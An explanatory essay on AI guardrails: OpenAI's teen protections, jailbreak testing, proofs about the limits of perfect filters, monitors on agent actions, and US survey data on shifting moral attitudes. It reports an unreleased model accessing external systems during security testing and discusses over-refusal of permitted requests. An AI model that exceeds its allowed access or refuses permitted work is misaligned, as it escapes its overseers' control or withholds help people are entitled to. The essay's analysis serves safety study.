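# Can AI guardrails keep pace with changing social values?

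## What are AI guardrails, and what would keeping pace mean?

An AI guardrail is any rule, training method, filter or runtime check that developers use to keep an AI system's behaviour within set limits. Guardrails make a chatbot refuse to help build a bomb, remove personal data from a reply, or wait for a person's approval before using a risky tool. Developers design them for the attackers, products and customs of the time, all of which change while the system is in use. Updating guardrails is partly an engineering problem, but it is also an ethical one because somebody has to decide what the new limits should be.

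The term "guardrails" comes from roadside barriers. The consulting firm McKinsey uses it for systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with its standards, policies and values, and adds that these systems don't guarantee safety, just as highway barriers don't prevent every injury. Engineers often use the term more narrowly. *guardscope* (2026), a study of controls on AI agents (systems that act through software tools), reserves it for software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The broad sense is more useful for thinking about values, since a new judgement about what is acceptable may require new wording, new training and new filters all at once.

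### One rule, followed through the layers

Suppose a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT a question about sex. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published enough about its rules for teenagers that an outsider can trace how the written rules lead to ChatGPT's reply.

The rules ChatGPT applies to a user depend on the user's estimated age. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*, reported that OpenAI does not verify ages but estimates them from signals such as the types of question a user asks. Users who seem to be under 18, or say they are, get a teen version that launched on 18 August 2026. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult gets the adult rules, even if the guardrails work as designed. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, listed the detection of logged-out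 teenagers and false ages among the things outsiders did not know.

The written policy is the text that sets out what the system may and may not do. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes the behaviour the company wants and leaves out most of how the company produces it. Users and outside developers can override the policy's defaults but not its hard rules. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, after the American Psychological Association had reviewed a draft. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), these put teen safety first even where it conflicts with other goals, and require the model to "treat teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults. The restrictions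 on sex that OpenAI lists concern explicit material and romantic or sexualised roleplay. A factual question about contraception falls under neither, so the restrictions are much narrower than Ortutay's headline suggests.

"Treat teens like teens" is too general for a machine to enforce, so somebody has to turn it into thresholds. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) acknowledges that even experienced teams struggle with this step, and that the results can include gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement and overly broad filtering. Our teenager's question illustrates the difficulty, because a sex-education leaflet and a pornographic story may share much of their vocabulary.

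Developers also build guardrails into training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company taught the model to treat under-18 users differently during post-training, the stage at which developers shape a model's conduct after it has learned from general text. When a user is known or predicted to be under 18, the model should apply tighter limits on sexual content and decline romantic roleplay. OpenAI tested this on difficult examples drawn from real use, in six categories that included sexual content. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six.

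Better scores are not a guarantee, though. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) point out that training examples cover only a small part of an effectively unlimited range of conversations, so any assurance from training is statistical. They also count over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the policy permits, as a persistent side effect. Developers can add written instructions to the start of a conversation, but these don't enforce compliance. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested chatbots on adolescent mental health conversations, found that even with a prompt about teenage users, the chatbots broke the limit on diagnosis in 60% of the cases where it applied (346 of 575). When the teenager pushed back against a limit, the failure rate on diagnosis rose by 9.9 percentage points with the prompt and 11.8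 without it.

Classifiers are separate models that check the conversation. Many sort text into fixed categories of harm and then block or flag it. Ramnauth and colleagues note that developers can replace such filters easily, but that the filters miss harms that are subtle, appear in less-studied languages, or fit none of the categories. Other classifiers, such as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard, take a written policy as input each time they run. OpenAI has published a policy on graphic sexual content for that model. ChatGPT also has a setting that makes replies to teenagers more cautious about sexual roleplay and other sensitive material. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* explains that teenagers cannot switch the setting off, but a parent with a linked account may be able to. Two 15-year-olds could therefore send the same request and get different answers.

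A chatbot that can browse might link to content it would never write, so limits on its tools matter. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists one such limit, a safe search setting in the company's Atlas browser that is on by default and hides explicit links from teenagers. Agents need more of these limits. *EffGen* (2026), a toolkit for building agents on small models, lets a developer allow a tool, forbid it, or require approval for each use. It inspects the agent's request before the tool runs, removes personal data from the result afterwards, and stops at the first check that fails. Ramnauth and colleagues see a trade-off in all such designs between broad coverage with weak enforcement and narrow coverage with strong enforcement. For example, a filter that reliably hides explicit links has no effect on the text of a reply.

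Human review comes last, and few conversations reach it. OpenAI states on its page about child sexual exploitation that its experts look at material only after a classifier has flagged potential abuse. In *Our commitment to community safety*, an April 2026 publication about violence, OpenAI explains that it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal but miss intent or nuance. A plain question about contraception should not trigger a flag, so a reviewer would probably never see it, or a bad answer to it, unless the teenager or a parent reported the answer.

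Guardrails can also be too cautious. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), a study with child safety experts, concluded that refusal, which benchmarks treat as the baseline for a safe response, can cause harm. The experts also worried about replies that offer the right resources in a way that discourages children from seeking help. For example, a guardrail that refused every question about sex would do well on a crude safety test but would not help a child who needed to ask about consent.

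### Three ways a guardrail goes out of date

Attackers find new ways around guardrails. OpenAI tested Astra against a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. Other models had written these prompts to beat earlier GPT versions, so those versions did worse than Astra, as OpenAI expected. A strong result on such a set shows that the developer has fixed known weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has written yet, which is why OpenAI also tests with attackers it kept out of training. Guardrails can also fail without an attacker. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user recalled that a bot kept using sexual language after the user had said they were underage.

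Guardrails can become outdated when the model changes or people put it to new uses. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in August 2026 the company deleted Model Spec guidance it had written for models that predated step-by-step reasoning. It has also added rules for agents, for images and sound, and for under-18s as its products expanded into those areas. In a more alarming case the same month, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal security testing, and that OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI had presumably never wanted its test models to access those systems, but its controls had fallen behind what the model could do.

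People's judgement of what is acceptable changes. Suppose every layer works perfectly and each 15-year-old gets exactly the answer the policy prescribes. Over ten years, however, most parents and doctors come to think teenagers should have much franker or much less frank information about sex. The policy would then be wrong by the standards of the people it serves, and better enforcement would make the answers more consistently wrong. Staleness is the gap between the values a guardrail reflects and the present values of the people it is meant to reflect.

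New attacks and new capabilities cause enforcement failures, in which the developer's aim is unchanged but the guardrails no longer achieve it. Fixing them sometimes includes writing a rule for a use nobody had foreseen. When people's judgement of what is acceptable changes, the aim itself comes into doubt, and ordinary testing will not reveal this. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow OpenAI's policy. A model could pass all of them even if most people had come to reject the policy.

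Real revisions can seldom be traced to a single cause. In the April version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) called for "refusal or extra caution" in response to certain harmful instructions. By the October version, it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", where a safe completion is a reply that helps as far as the policy allows. The change could reflect a better technique, a new view of how much refusal is proper, or both. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes updated principles that go beyond a ban on romantic roleplay. ChatGPT should also avoid romantic language, avoid encouraging emotional dependence, and never imply that it has feelings. The public may have come to expect more, or evidence of harm may have built up. OpenAI had also faced outside pressure. In December 2025, eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reported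 on demands from lawmakers and bereaved parents, and on lawsuits alleging that the existing guardrails were inadequate.

### The update cycle

Whatever the cause, a full revision goes through roughly these steps:

1. Notice a change. OpenAI names public feedback, problems its own staff find, shifts in its wider safety policies, and new products as the usual prompts for a revision.
2. Decide whether to respond. A wave of complaints may reflect a lasting shift, a passing row or an organised campaign, and leaving the rule alone is sometimes right.
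3. Rewrite the policy. At OpenAI any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text.
4. Change the enforcement: retrain the model, edit or replace classifiers, adjust tool limits and product settings.
5. Test for violations that slip through and for permitted requests that the system now refuses.
6. Release the new version.
7. Watch how it behaves in use, which leads back to noticing.

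A guardrail keeps pace when this cycle takes less time than the change it responds to. Suppose opinion on a rule moves steadily by 4 percentage points a year, and a developer runs one six-month cycle after another. Each revision reflects opinion as it stood when the cycle began, so the rule is 2 points behind at release and 4 points behind when the next revision replaces it. In general, if opinion moves at rate *r* and a cycle takes time *T*, the gap runs between *rT* and 2*rT*, and halving the cycle halves the gap. If opinion instead shifts suddenly just after a cycle begins, the rule stays wrong for nearly two cycles.

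A developer can keep pace with one kind of change and fall behind on another. A new jailbreak gets around a rule that everyone still wants, so engineers can repair the guardrail without rewriting the rule, but attackers may produce another jailbreak within days. Public opinion usually changes more slowly, but responding to it requires deciding what the rule should be, and people will disagree about that.

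Cycle length also depends on whether one measures written policy, training or product settings. OpenAI aims to keep the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of its models, and acknowledges that training may lag behind the text. It published the under-18 principles on 18 December 2025, and the system card describing new under-18 training in Astra came out eight and a half months later, on 3 September 2026. Yet some product-level content protections for users who gave their age as under 18 were in place before OpenAI published the principles.

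### Should the rules bend at all?

The first reason to treat guardrails as an ongoing process is misuse. In a foreword to OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), the co-chairs of the Attorney General Alliance's AI task force wrote that "the threat evolves constantly, and static solutions are insufficient." Ramnauth and colleagues make a similar argument from robotics, where engineers do not assume that a machine that has learned to behave safely will keep doing so, and build in a separate mechanism to monitor it and intervene. These are good reasons to keep repairing how the rules are enforced, but they do not support changing the rules to follow public opinion.

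McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and defined value alignment as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting ethical and political demands of different groups. They also note that AI agents may shape human values as well as serve them. If so, freezing a system's rules can affect what people value. For example, a chatbot that treats sex as unmentionable, used daily by millions of teenagers, could help preserve the attitude its designers happened to hold. This danger is usually called value lock-in, in which systems that do not adapt entrench the values of one period or group.

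The opposing worry is that a rule that changes with public opinion won't protect people when the majority turns against them, which is when they need protection most. If a country grew hostile to gay teenagers, a chatbot that followed public opinion would stop answering their questions just as they ran out of other people to ask. A more ordinary risk is that a procedure that lets a company tighten its rules quickly also lets it loosen them quickly under pressure from a government or its own sales targets.

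OpenAI tries to meet both concerns. It wants a Model Spec that can evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target", and it compares the document to a constitution supplemented by case law. Because the rules are published, any change to them is public. Constitutions commonly make some provisions much harder to amend than others, and a developer could likewise hold a few protections firm while revising the rest. The Model Spec's hard rules look like such protections, but they bind users and outside developers, while OpenAI can rewrite them through the same internal process as everything else. They are kept in place mainly by the company's own restraint and the publicity a change would attract. Making these rules harder to change would bring back the danger of lock-in, since people would choose which ones to protect according to the values of their own time.

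## Can any fixed set of guardrails be enough?

If developers could build guardrails that withstood every possible prompt, they would not need to keep updating them against attackers. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, based the proof on work that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. NIST concluded that developers should constantly search for weaknesses and fix what they find. That is good advice, but the proof does not support it in the way the announcement suggests. A November 2026 paper answers the question more precisely, concluding that a perfect guardrail is possible for some kinds of rule and impossible for others.

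### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025; published in IEEE Security & Privacy, May 2026) starts with a policy that sorts prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones. There must be infinitely many forbidden prompts. If there were finitely many, one would be the longest, but adding a harmless sentence to it would produce a longer prompt that still contains the forbidden request.

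Vassilev then represents every kind of guardrail, from filters to monitoring, as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. For a guardrail, the natural statement is "the policy forbids prompt *x*". If the policy forbade some prompt but the checker could not verify any proof of this, the prompt would get through.

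Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The article uses a later version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the complexity of a text, roughly the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print the letter A a million times, but a text with no pattern needs a program about as long as the text itself. Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, states that for every sound system of this kind there is a number *c* such that the system cannot prove of any particular text that its complexity exceeds *c*, although infinitely many texts have complexity greater than *c*. Chaitin took *c* to reflect the power of the system, but Raatikainen shows that it depends on an arbitrary choice of how to number programs, so it would be no use for comparing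 the strength of two systems or two sets of guardrails.

To apply this to prompts, we can choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts. We can then write a program that searches through longer and longer forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. This program consists of a fixed core and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is 1,000,000, it takes 20 bits, so with a core of, say, 5,000 bits the program is 5,020 bits long. If the search succeeded, this program would output a prompt that no program under a million bits can output. The search therefore never succeeds,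 and the checker can't verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of nearly all of them.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Vassilev concludes that, whatever policy an AI system has, some adversarial prompts will evade it. NIST made the same claim to the public, and Help Net Security repeated it in the headline *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

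But the body of the article gives "the policy forbids this prompt" as an example of what the checker must verify, while the proof in the appendix uses the statement about program length. A checker that cannot establish a prompt's complexity may still easily tell that the policy forbids it. The argument also doesn't depend on the prompts being dangerous, since the same reasoning shows that the checker cannot verify the complexity of polite questions about the weather.

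Suppose a policy forbids only prompts that contain one particular insult. Infinitely many prompts contain the word, so the proof applies, and there are truths about program length that the checker cannot verify. Yet a filter that scans for the word enforces the policy perfectly, blocking every forbidden prompt and no others. The policy is still crude, because it stops a teenager from asking what the word means and allows every other insult.

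Another difficulty is that the search program, as written, needs a complete list of the forbidden prompts of each length, because it goes through all those up to a given length before moving on to longer ones. Anyone who could produce those lists could build a perfect filter by looking up each incoming prompt. A rearranged search could use a list that grows in no particular order, but a guardrail with access to that list would still eventually recognise every forbidden prompt.

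Vassilev gives a separate version of the theorem for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. With that limit, the number of forbidden prompts is finite, and programs of *n* bits or fewer may be able to output all of them. If they can, the statement about program length is false, and the proof counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not accept that false statement.

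None of this makes guardrails secure. It means that the evidence of their weakness has to come from somewhere else.

### When a perfect guard exists

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) examines which policies a program could enforce without error. It defines a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a program that looks at a prompt and the model's output and then passes or blocks the output. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. The second condition is needed because a guard could meet the first by blocking everything.

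Their answer depends on whether the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any text and correctly determine, in a finite number of steps, whether the policy forbids it. An algorithm that finds every violation but runs forever on some permitted texts does not qualify. Decidability is different from completeness, the property Gödel's theorem concerns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes that some theories are incomplete but decidable.

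Amer and colleagues prove that for a model that can output any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the guard can run it on each output and block whatever the policy forbids. Conversely, an exact guard can be used to build an algorithm that decides whether the policy forbids a given text. The guard is only guaranteed to be right about texts the model actually produces, so the algorithm first searches through prompts and the model's random choices until a combination yields the text. This search must end because the model can output any finite text. The algorithm then gives the guard that prompt and the text, and the guard's verdict is correct.

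If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a programmer could attach a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. This holds however well the guard is engineered, and even if the guard is a language model. A guard that lets no forbidden output through must block infinitely many permitted outputs.

The listed insult is a decidable policy, because a program can scan any text for it in time proportional to the text's length. A policy that forbids any computer code that would delete the user's files is undecidable. For any computation, somebody could write code that runs it and deletes the files only if it finishes. A guard that judged all such code correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given computation finishes, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that.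 *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that tests one even number after another and takes a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unproved when Pérez-Acle wrote.

The same reasoning extends from single outputs to whole AI systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, to whether a system is safe. No algorithm can determine for every possible system whether its behaviour is safe on every input, although an algorithm can check facts about how a system is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states.

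Much of the harm that text does depends on how a reader responds, and the theorem is less applicable to that kind of harm. Amer and colleagues extend it to an imaginary reader who has unlimited time and memory and carries out any encoded program exactly, but they add that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The theorem also applies only to a definite set of forbidden outputs. OpenAI's instruction to "treat teens like teens" does not define such a set until somebody specifies which replies would break it.

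These are some of the cases Amer and colleagues work through:

| What the rule forbids | Is error-free enforcement possible? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Text containing a listed phrase | Yes | A program can scan for the phrase |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | No algorithm sorts all true statements from false ones |
| Code that would ever take a harmful action | No | A guard would have to solve Turing's problem |
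| Code that would take a harmful action in its first 1,000 steps | Yes | The guard can run the code for 1,000 steps |
| A listed action by a running program | Yes, if a monitor sees every action and can stop it | The monitor waits for the action and has nothing to predict |

### Finite systems

Chatbots have a maximum output length, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. The limit makes the number of forbidden outputs finite, so a program could in principle act as an exact guard by storing a list of them all. But the list would be impractically long, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the fragments from which it builds text, has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible outputs of just 100 tokens. Amer and colleagues note that for an undecidable policy no general method produces the guard for every maximum length, but they do not claim that the guard for any particular system would require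 a lot of computing resources.

Other results suggest that guardrails can require a prohibitive amount of computation. Pérez-Acle studied a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. A time limit on the program makes every rule checkable, but a gatekeeper that is always right must in some cases take about as long as the program would take to run. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models have harmful prompts that no filter can tell from innocent ones unless it uses computing resources comparable to the model's. They acknowledge that the models they constructed for the proof behave in contrived ways, and the theorem leaves open whether any commercial chatbot has this property.

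Worst cases may also be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested them for different numbers of steps. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 16-step test passed 2.9%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But every gatekeeper that took a shortcut failed against programs written to defeat it. Random programs are a poor model of what people ask an AI to write, but the contrast between ordinary and hostile inputs probably applies to chatbots too, since their filters receive both.

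The theorem of Amer and colleagues does not set a minimum error rate either, because infinitely many mistakes can all occur on texts that almost never come up. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of texts accounts for nearly all outputs. A guard that allowed only the permitted texts in that collection would never let a forbidden output through, and with a large enough collection it would block permitted outputs as rarely as desired. Such a guard always exists, but if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can construct it for every collection.

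Developers can sometimes avoid judging text by monitoring an agent's actions instead. A monitor can block an attempt to delete files as it happens, without having predicted it from the code. EffGen similarly requires approval before a risky tool runs. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor enforces a ban on listed actions exactly if it sees every action and can stop each one. But when the harm lies in what a person reads, the action to block is the delivery of the text, so the monitor has to judge the text.

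### Stating the errors a policy will accept

Amer and colleagues recommend against using the word "never" in rules about the meaning or effect of a text. They say a policy should instead state the error rate it tolerates, the pattern of use and kind of attacker to which that rate applies, and who reviews the mistakes. They present this as advice about making honest promises, since the mathematics shows only that some errors are unavoidable, and people must still choose which ones to accept.

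There is a strong practical case for setting separate limits on missed violations and wrongful refusals. Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day and its filter gets one in 100,000 wrong. The filter then makes 1,000 mistakes a day, some of them missed violations and others refusals of permitted requests. Separate limits give engineers guidance on how many wrongful refusals to accept to catch one more violation, which an absolute ban on violations does not.

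A single average would not be enough, because attackers choose their prompts. If attackers account for a share *α* of all uses, obtain forbidden output with probability *σ*, and cause a loss of at least *λ* with each success, the expected loss per use is at least *ασλ*. For example, if one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, 1% of those attempts succeed, and each success causes a loss of $1 million, the expected loss is $1 per use, even if the filter almost never errs with ordinary people.

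A system has a failure rate even if its developer doesn't state one, though critics could reply that publishing a tolerated rate looks like permission, and few regulators would want to name an acceptable number of bomb recipes. Unless someone measures the rate, nobody can tell whether an update made things better or worse. A measured rate holds only for the users and attackers of the time, so a developer who publishes a tolerance must keep measuring.

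### What NIST's advice rests on

NIST recommends that red teams, who deliberately try to make a system fail, constantly search for harmful prompts before attackers find them, and that developers keep updating their guardrails in response. It also advises organisations to plan for successful attacks so that they can limit the damage and recover quickly. These measures are meant to make finding a new weakness take more resources than attackers have, but Vassilev does not expect them to make any system unbreakable.

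The proof does little to justify this programme, even for a reader who accepts its conclusion. An updated set of guardrails is still finite, so if the theorem showed a hole in the old set, it would also show one in every later version. Updates make an attacker's work harder only if they make the remaining holes harder to find, and the theorem has no bearing on whether they do. Vassilev acknowledges that the theorem gives defenders no explicit guidelines, and writes only that updating the policy with newly discovered prompts "may be effective".

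Experience provides better evidence. Vassilev cites a large and growing body of known attacks, and a public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. This is strong evidence that current guardrails need work, but not that the work will make attacks too expensive to attempt. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev notes that exploiting unknown flaws in traditional software has often required a state's resources, which suggests that defenders can make attacks more expensive. But chatbots accept ordinary language, and its ambiguity gives attackers far more options. Vassilev also warns that once attackers find a flaw in one company's system, somebody soon exploits it in others that share the weakness. Finding a flaw may therefore be worth the expense even if attacking a single target would not justify it.

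Planning for failure has the strongest support of the three because it depends only on the claim that guardrails sometimes fail, which nobody disputes. The result on observed actions also suggests starting with monitors on what an agent does. If an agent cannot delete files or send money without passing a monitor, it can do less damage when a filter misjudges a text.

### Perfect enforcement of the wrong rule

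All these results take the policy as given. Vassilev defines alignment as following whatever policy the organisation running the system has set, arguing that no universal definition of good and bad behaviour exists. By that definition, a chatbot that perfectly enforced a cruel or outdated policy would be aligned. Pérez-Acle leaves the question of whose values the rules should encode out of the mathematics.

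Amer and colleagues treat the question as an ethical one, and argue that "successful enforcement cannot validate the purpose it serves." Strict enforcement might make a bad policy harder to correct, because the guard could block the warning or argument that would have exposed the defect. A lack of criticism in the outputs that get through would then be poor evidence that the policy is sound. They present this failure as a possibility, which their theorem does not prove. They conclude that people need ways to challenge a policy that do not depend on what the policy lets them see.

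The filter for one listed insult could keep applying its rule correctly after the rule has stopped making sense. Suppose that, a generation after the developer wrote the rule, the people the word once insulted have adopted it as their own name. The filter would now stop them from using that name for themselves.

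## How fast do social values and language change?

Few attitudes have shifted as far in living memory as American opinion on same-sex marriage. In March 1996, 27% of adults told the polling firm Gallup that marriages between homosexuals should be "recognized by the law as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages". Gallup (2026) has asked nearly the same question ever since. Support reached 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65% in a May 2026 telephone survey of 1,001 adults, which had a margin of error of 4 percentage points.

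The rise from 27% to 71% was a famously rapid moral change, but it took 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year, which is slow by the standards of software. By the time a rule is replaced, it reflects opinion from two update cycles earlier. A developer working in six-month cycles would therefore never have been more than two points behind, while one working in five-year cycles would have fallen up to ten years, or 17 points, behind.

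American attitudes toward same-sex relations changed at an uneven pace. The General Social Survey, which the research organisation NORC has run since 1972, asks about sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. *Not Wrong at All* (2022) reports that the share of Americans who called such relations "not wrong at all" rose only from 11% in 1973 to 13% in 1990. It then climbed to 61% by 2021. In 2024 it was 55%, the first clear reversal in three decades.

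Other moral judgements have turned as well. In June 2026, Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reported that the share of respondents calling a behavior "morally acceptable" was at a record low for six of the 20 behaviors surveyed: birth control, gambling, cloning animals, the death penalty, medical testing on animals, and changing one's gender. Acceptance of birth control fell from 90% to 83% in a year. The lows don't all fit one party's views, since Republicans are more likely than Democrats to accept the death penalty and animal testing. Americans may have become stricter in general, or something about the 2026 sample may have lowered many of the results. Gallup asked only about 750 people each question, with a margin of error of 5 points.

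The item closest to our 15-year-old's question is about sex between teenagers. Acceptance rose from 32% in 2013 to 46% in 2022, then fell to 35% in 2026. If a developer had loosened a rule in 2022 to match the trend, the rule would no longer have matched public opinion by 2026. But people who think teenage sex is wrong may still want teenagers to get accurate answers about contraception, so the figures are only a rough guide to what a chatbot should tell teenagers.

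In the General Social Survey, support for legal abortion "for any reason" rose from 44% in 2010 to 50% in 2018 and 60% in 2024, while acceptance of same-sex relations was falling. Later polling suggests this rise has also stopped. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, found 61% support for abortion for any reason in June 2024, up from 49% three years earlier (*Support for legal abortion increased since Roe v. Wade was overturned*, 2024), but 52% in a later poll (*Support for legal abortion remains strong*).

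| Judgement | Survey | Early reading | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage should be valid | Gallup | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022, 2023) | 65% (2026) |
| Gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable | Gallup | 40% (2001) | 71% (2022) | 62% (2026) |
| Same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" | General Social Survey | 11% (1973) | 61% (2021) | 55% (2024) |
| Sex between teenagers is morally acceptable | Gallup | 32% (2013) | 46% (2022) | 35% (2026) |
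| Abortion should be legal for any reason | General Social Survey | 44% (2010) | 60% (2024) | 60% (2024) |

These figures are all American, but chatbots have users almost everywhere. In the comparable British Social Attitudes survey, the share of respondents calling same-sex relations "not wrong at all" fell from 17% in 1983 to 11% in 1987, during the AIDS epidemic, then rose to 67% by 2022. Judging whether the current American reversal will also be temporary requires forecasting and tests that separate lasting shifts from noise.

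### Changed minds and new generations

A population's average opinion can move because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace older people who die. Replacement is slow. If adults live for about 60 years after turning 18, roughly one in 60 leaves the adult population each year and a newcomer takes their place. Even if the newcomers were 40 points more supportive than those they replaced, the average would rise by only about 0.7 points a year. Support for same-sex marriage rose more than twice as fast, so many people must have changed their minds.

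Figures by age confirm this. *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), a report by the research institute PRRI based on interviews with more than 22,000 adults in 2025, also put support for same-sex marriage at 65%. Among people aged 65 and over, support rose from 41% in 2015 to 61% in 2025. Nearly everyone in that group in 2025 had been at least 55 in 2015, when support among people aged 50 to 64 was 48%. The aging of that younger group could not by itself have raised support among people aged 65 and over to 61%.

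Support among adults under 30 moved the other way, falling from 71% to 67% over the same decade, and the gap between the youngest and oldest groups narrowed from 30 points to 6. With a gap that small, generational replacement would add almost nothing to future support. Gallup, however, still finds a wide gap, with 78% support among those aged 18 to 34 and 52% among those 55 and over. In 2024, Gallup's *Same-Sex Relations, Marriage Still Supported by Most in U.S* suggested that growth in support should resume in the coming decades if younger adults keep their higher support.

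Developers get years of warning when values shift because younger generations replace older ones, and such shifts seldom reverse quickly. When values shift because people change their minds, those people can change them back, and an annual survey may detect the reversal only after it has happened.

### What an average can hide

Support for same-sex marriage has fallen six points nationally, but the change differs sharply by party. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that Democrats' support was 87% in both 2022 and 2026, while Republicans' fell from 55% to 37%. The gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 50, and Republican support fell by an average of 4.5 points a year, nearly three times the pace of the long national rise.

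A developer who tracks only average opinion can miss opposing shifts within groups. In PRRI surveys, overall support for laws protecting gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people from discrimination in jobs, housing and public accommodations was 71% in 2015 and 72% in 2025. Over that decade, support fell from 80% to 70% among adults under 30 and rose from 61% to 74% among those 65 and over.

Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors*, which covers 25 years of data up to 2025, found that the gap between the parties had widened on 12 of 20 issues, stayed about the same on six and narrowed on two.

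The size of the partisan divide is less certain. PRRI and Gallup both found 65% total support for same-sex marriage, but PRRI found 49% support among Republicans, 12 points more than Gallup. PRRI surveyed nearly 7,000 Republicans and Gallup a few hundred, which is a reason to trust PRRI's figure more, although the surveys took place at different times. In the General Social Survey, acceptance of same-sex relations fell by seven points among Republicans between 2021 and 2024, but also by five among Democrats. All three surveys show a national decline from the peak, but they differ on which groups changed.

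### When the survey changes

Some apparent changes in values come from changes in how pollsters ask about them. Gallup found 33% support for same-sex marriage in March 2004, without first asking other questions about gay rights. It found 42% in early May, when it asked those questions first, and 32% in July. The wording may also have differed slightly. The gap of nine or ten points is as large as five or six years of change at the long-run rate.

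The General Social Survey had a bigger disruption when NORC, which had interviewed people face to face until 2018, moved it to the web in 2021 because of the pandemic. NORC has mixed the two methods since 2022. Its *What's New in 2024* cautions that differences between recent results and the historical trend may reflect real change, the new methods, or both. Pew Research Center (2021) faced the same difficulty with its figures on religion after moving most of its American surveys from telephone to online.

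Religion shows how misleading a change of method can be. Michael Hout, a sociologist who studies the survey, told the Christian news outlet Word&Way that measures of personal faith had been fairly steady and "then they fell off a cliff". Schnabel, Bock and Hout (2024) concluded in *Switch to Web-Based Surveys During COVID-19 Pandemic Left Out the Most Religious* that the rapid decline was a false impression. Leaving out very religious Americans, who tend to be less accepting of same-sex relations, would probably also have inflated acceptance in 2021 and so exaggerated the fall that followed. But it can't easily explain all of that fall, because NORC used the same design in 2022 and 2024, and acceptance dropped from 61% to 55% between them.

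### New words and old filters

Pollsters have had to change their vocabulary too. Gallup asked about the morality of "homosexual behavior" until 2004, "homosexual relations" from 2006 to 2008, and "gay or lesbian relations" from 2009. In May 2006 it also tried two versions of its marriage question. Support was 39% in the half of the sample asked about "homosexuals" and 42% in the half asked about "same-sex couples", a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents evidently understood both versions, but a filter that matches words would treat them as different texts.

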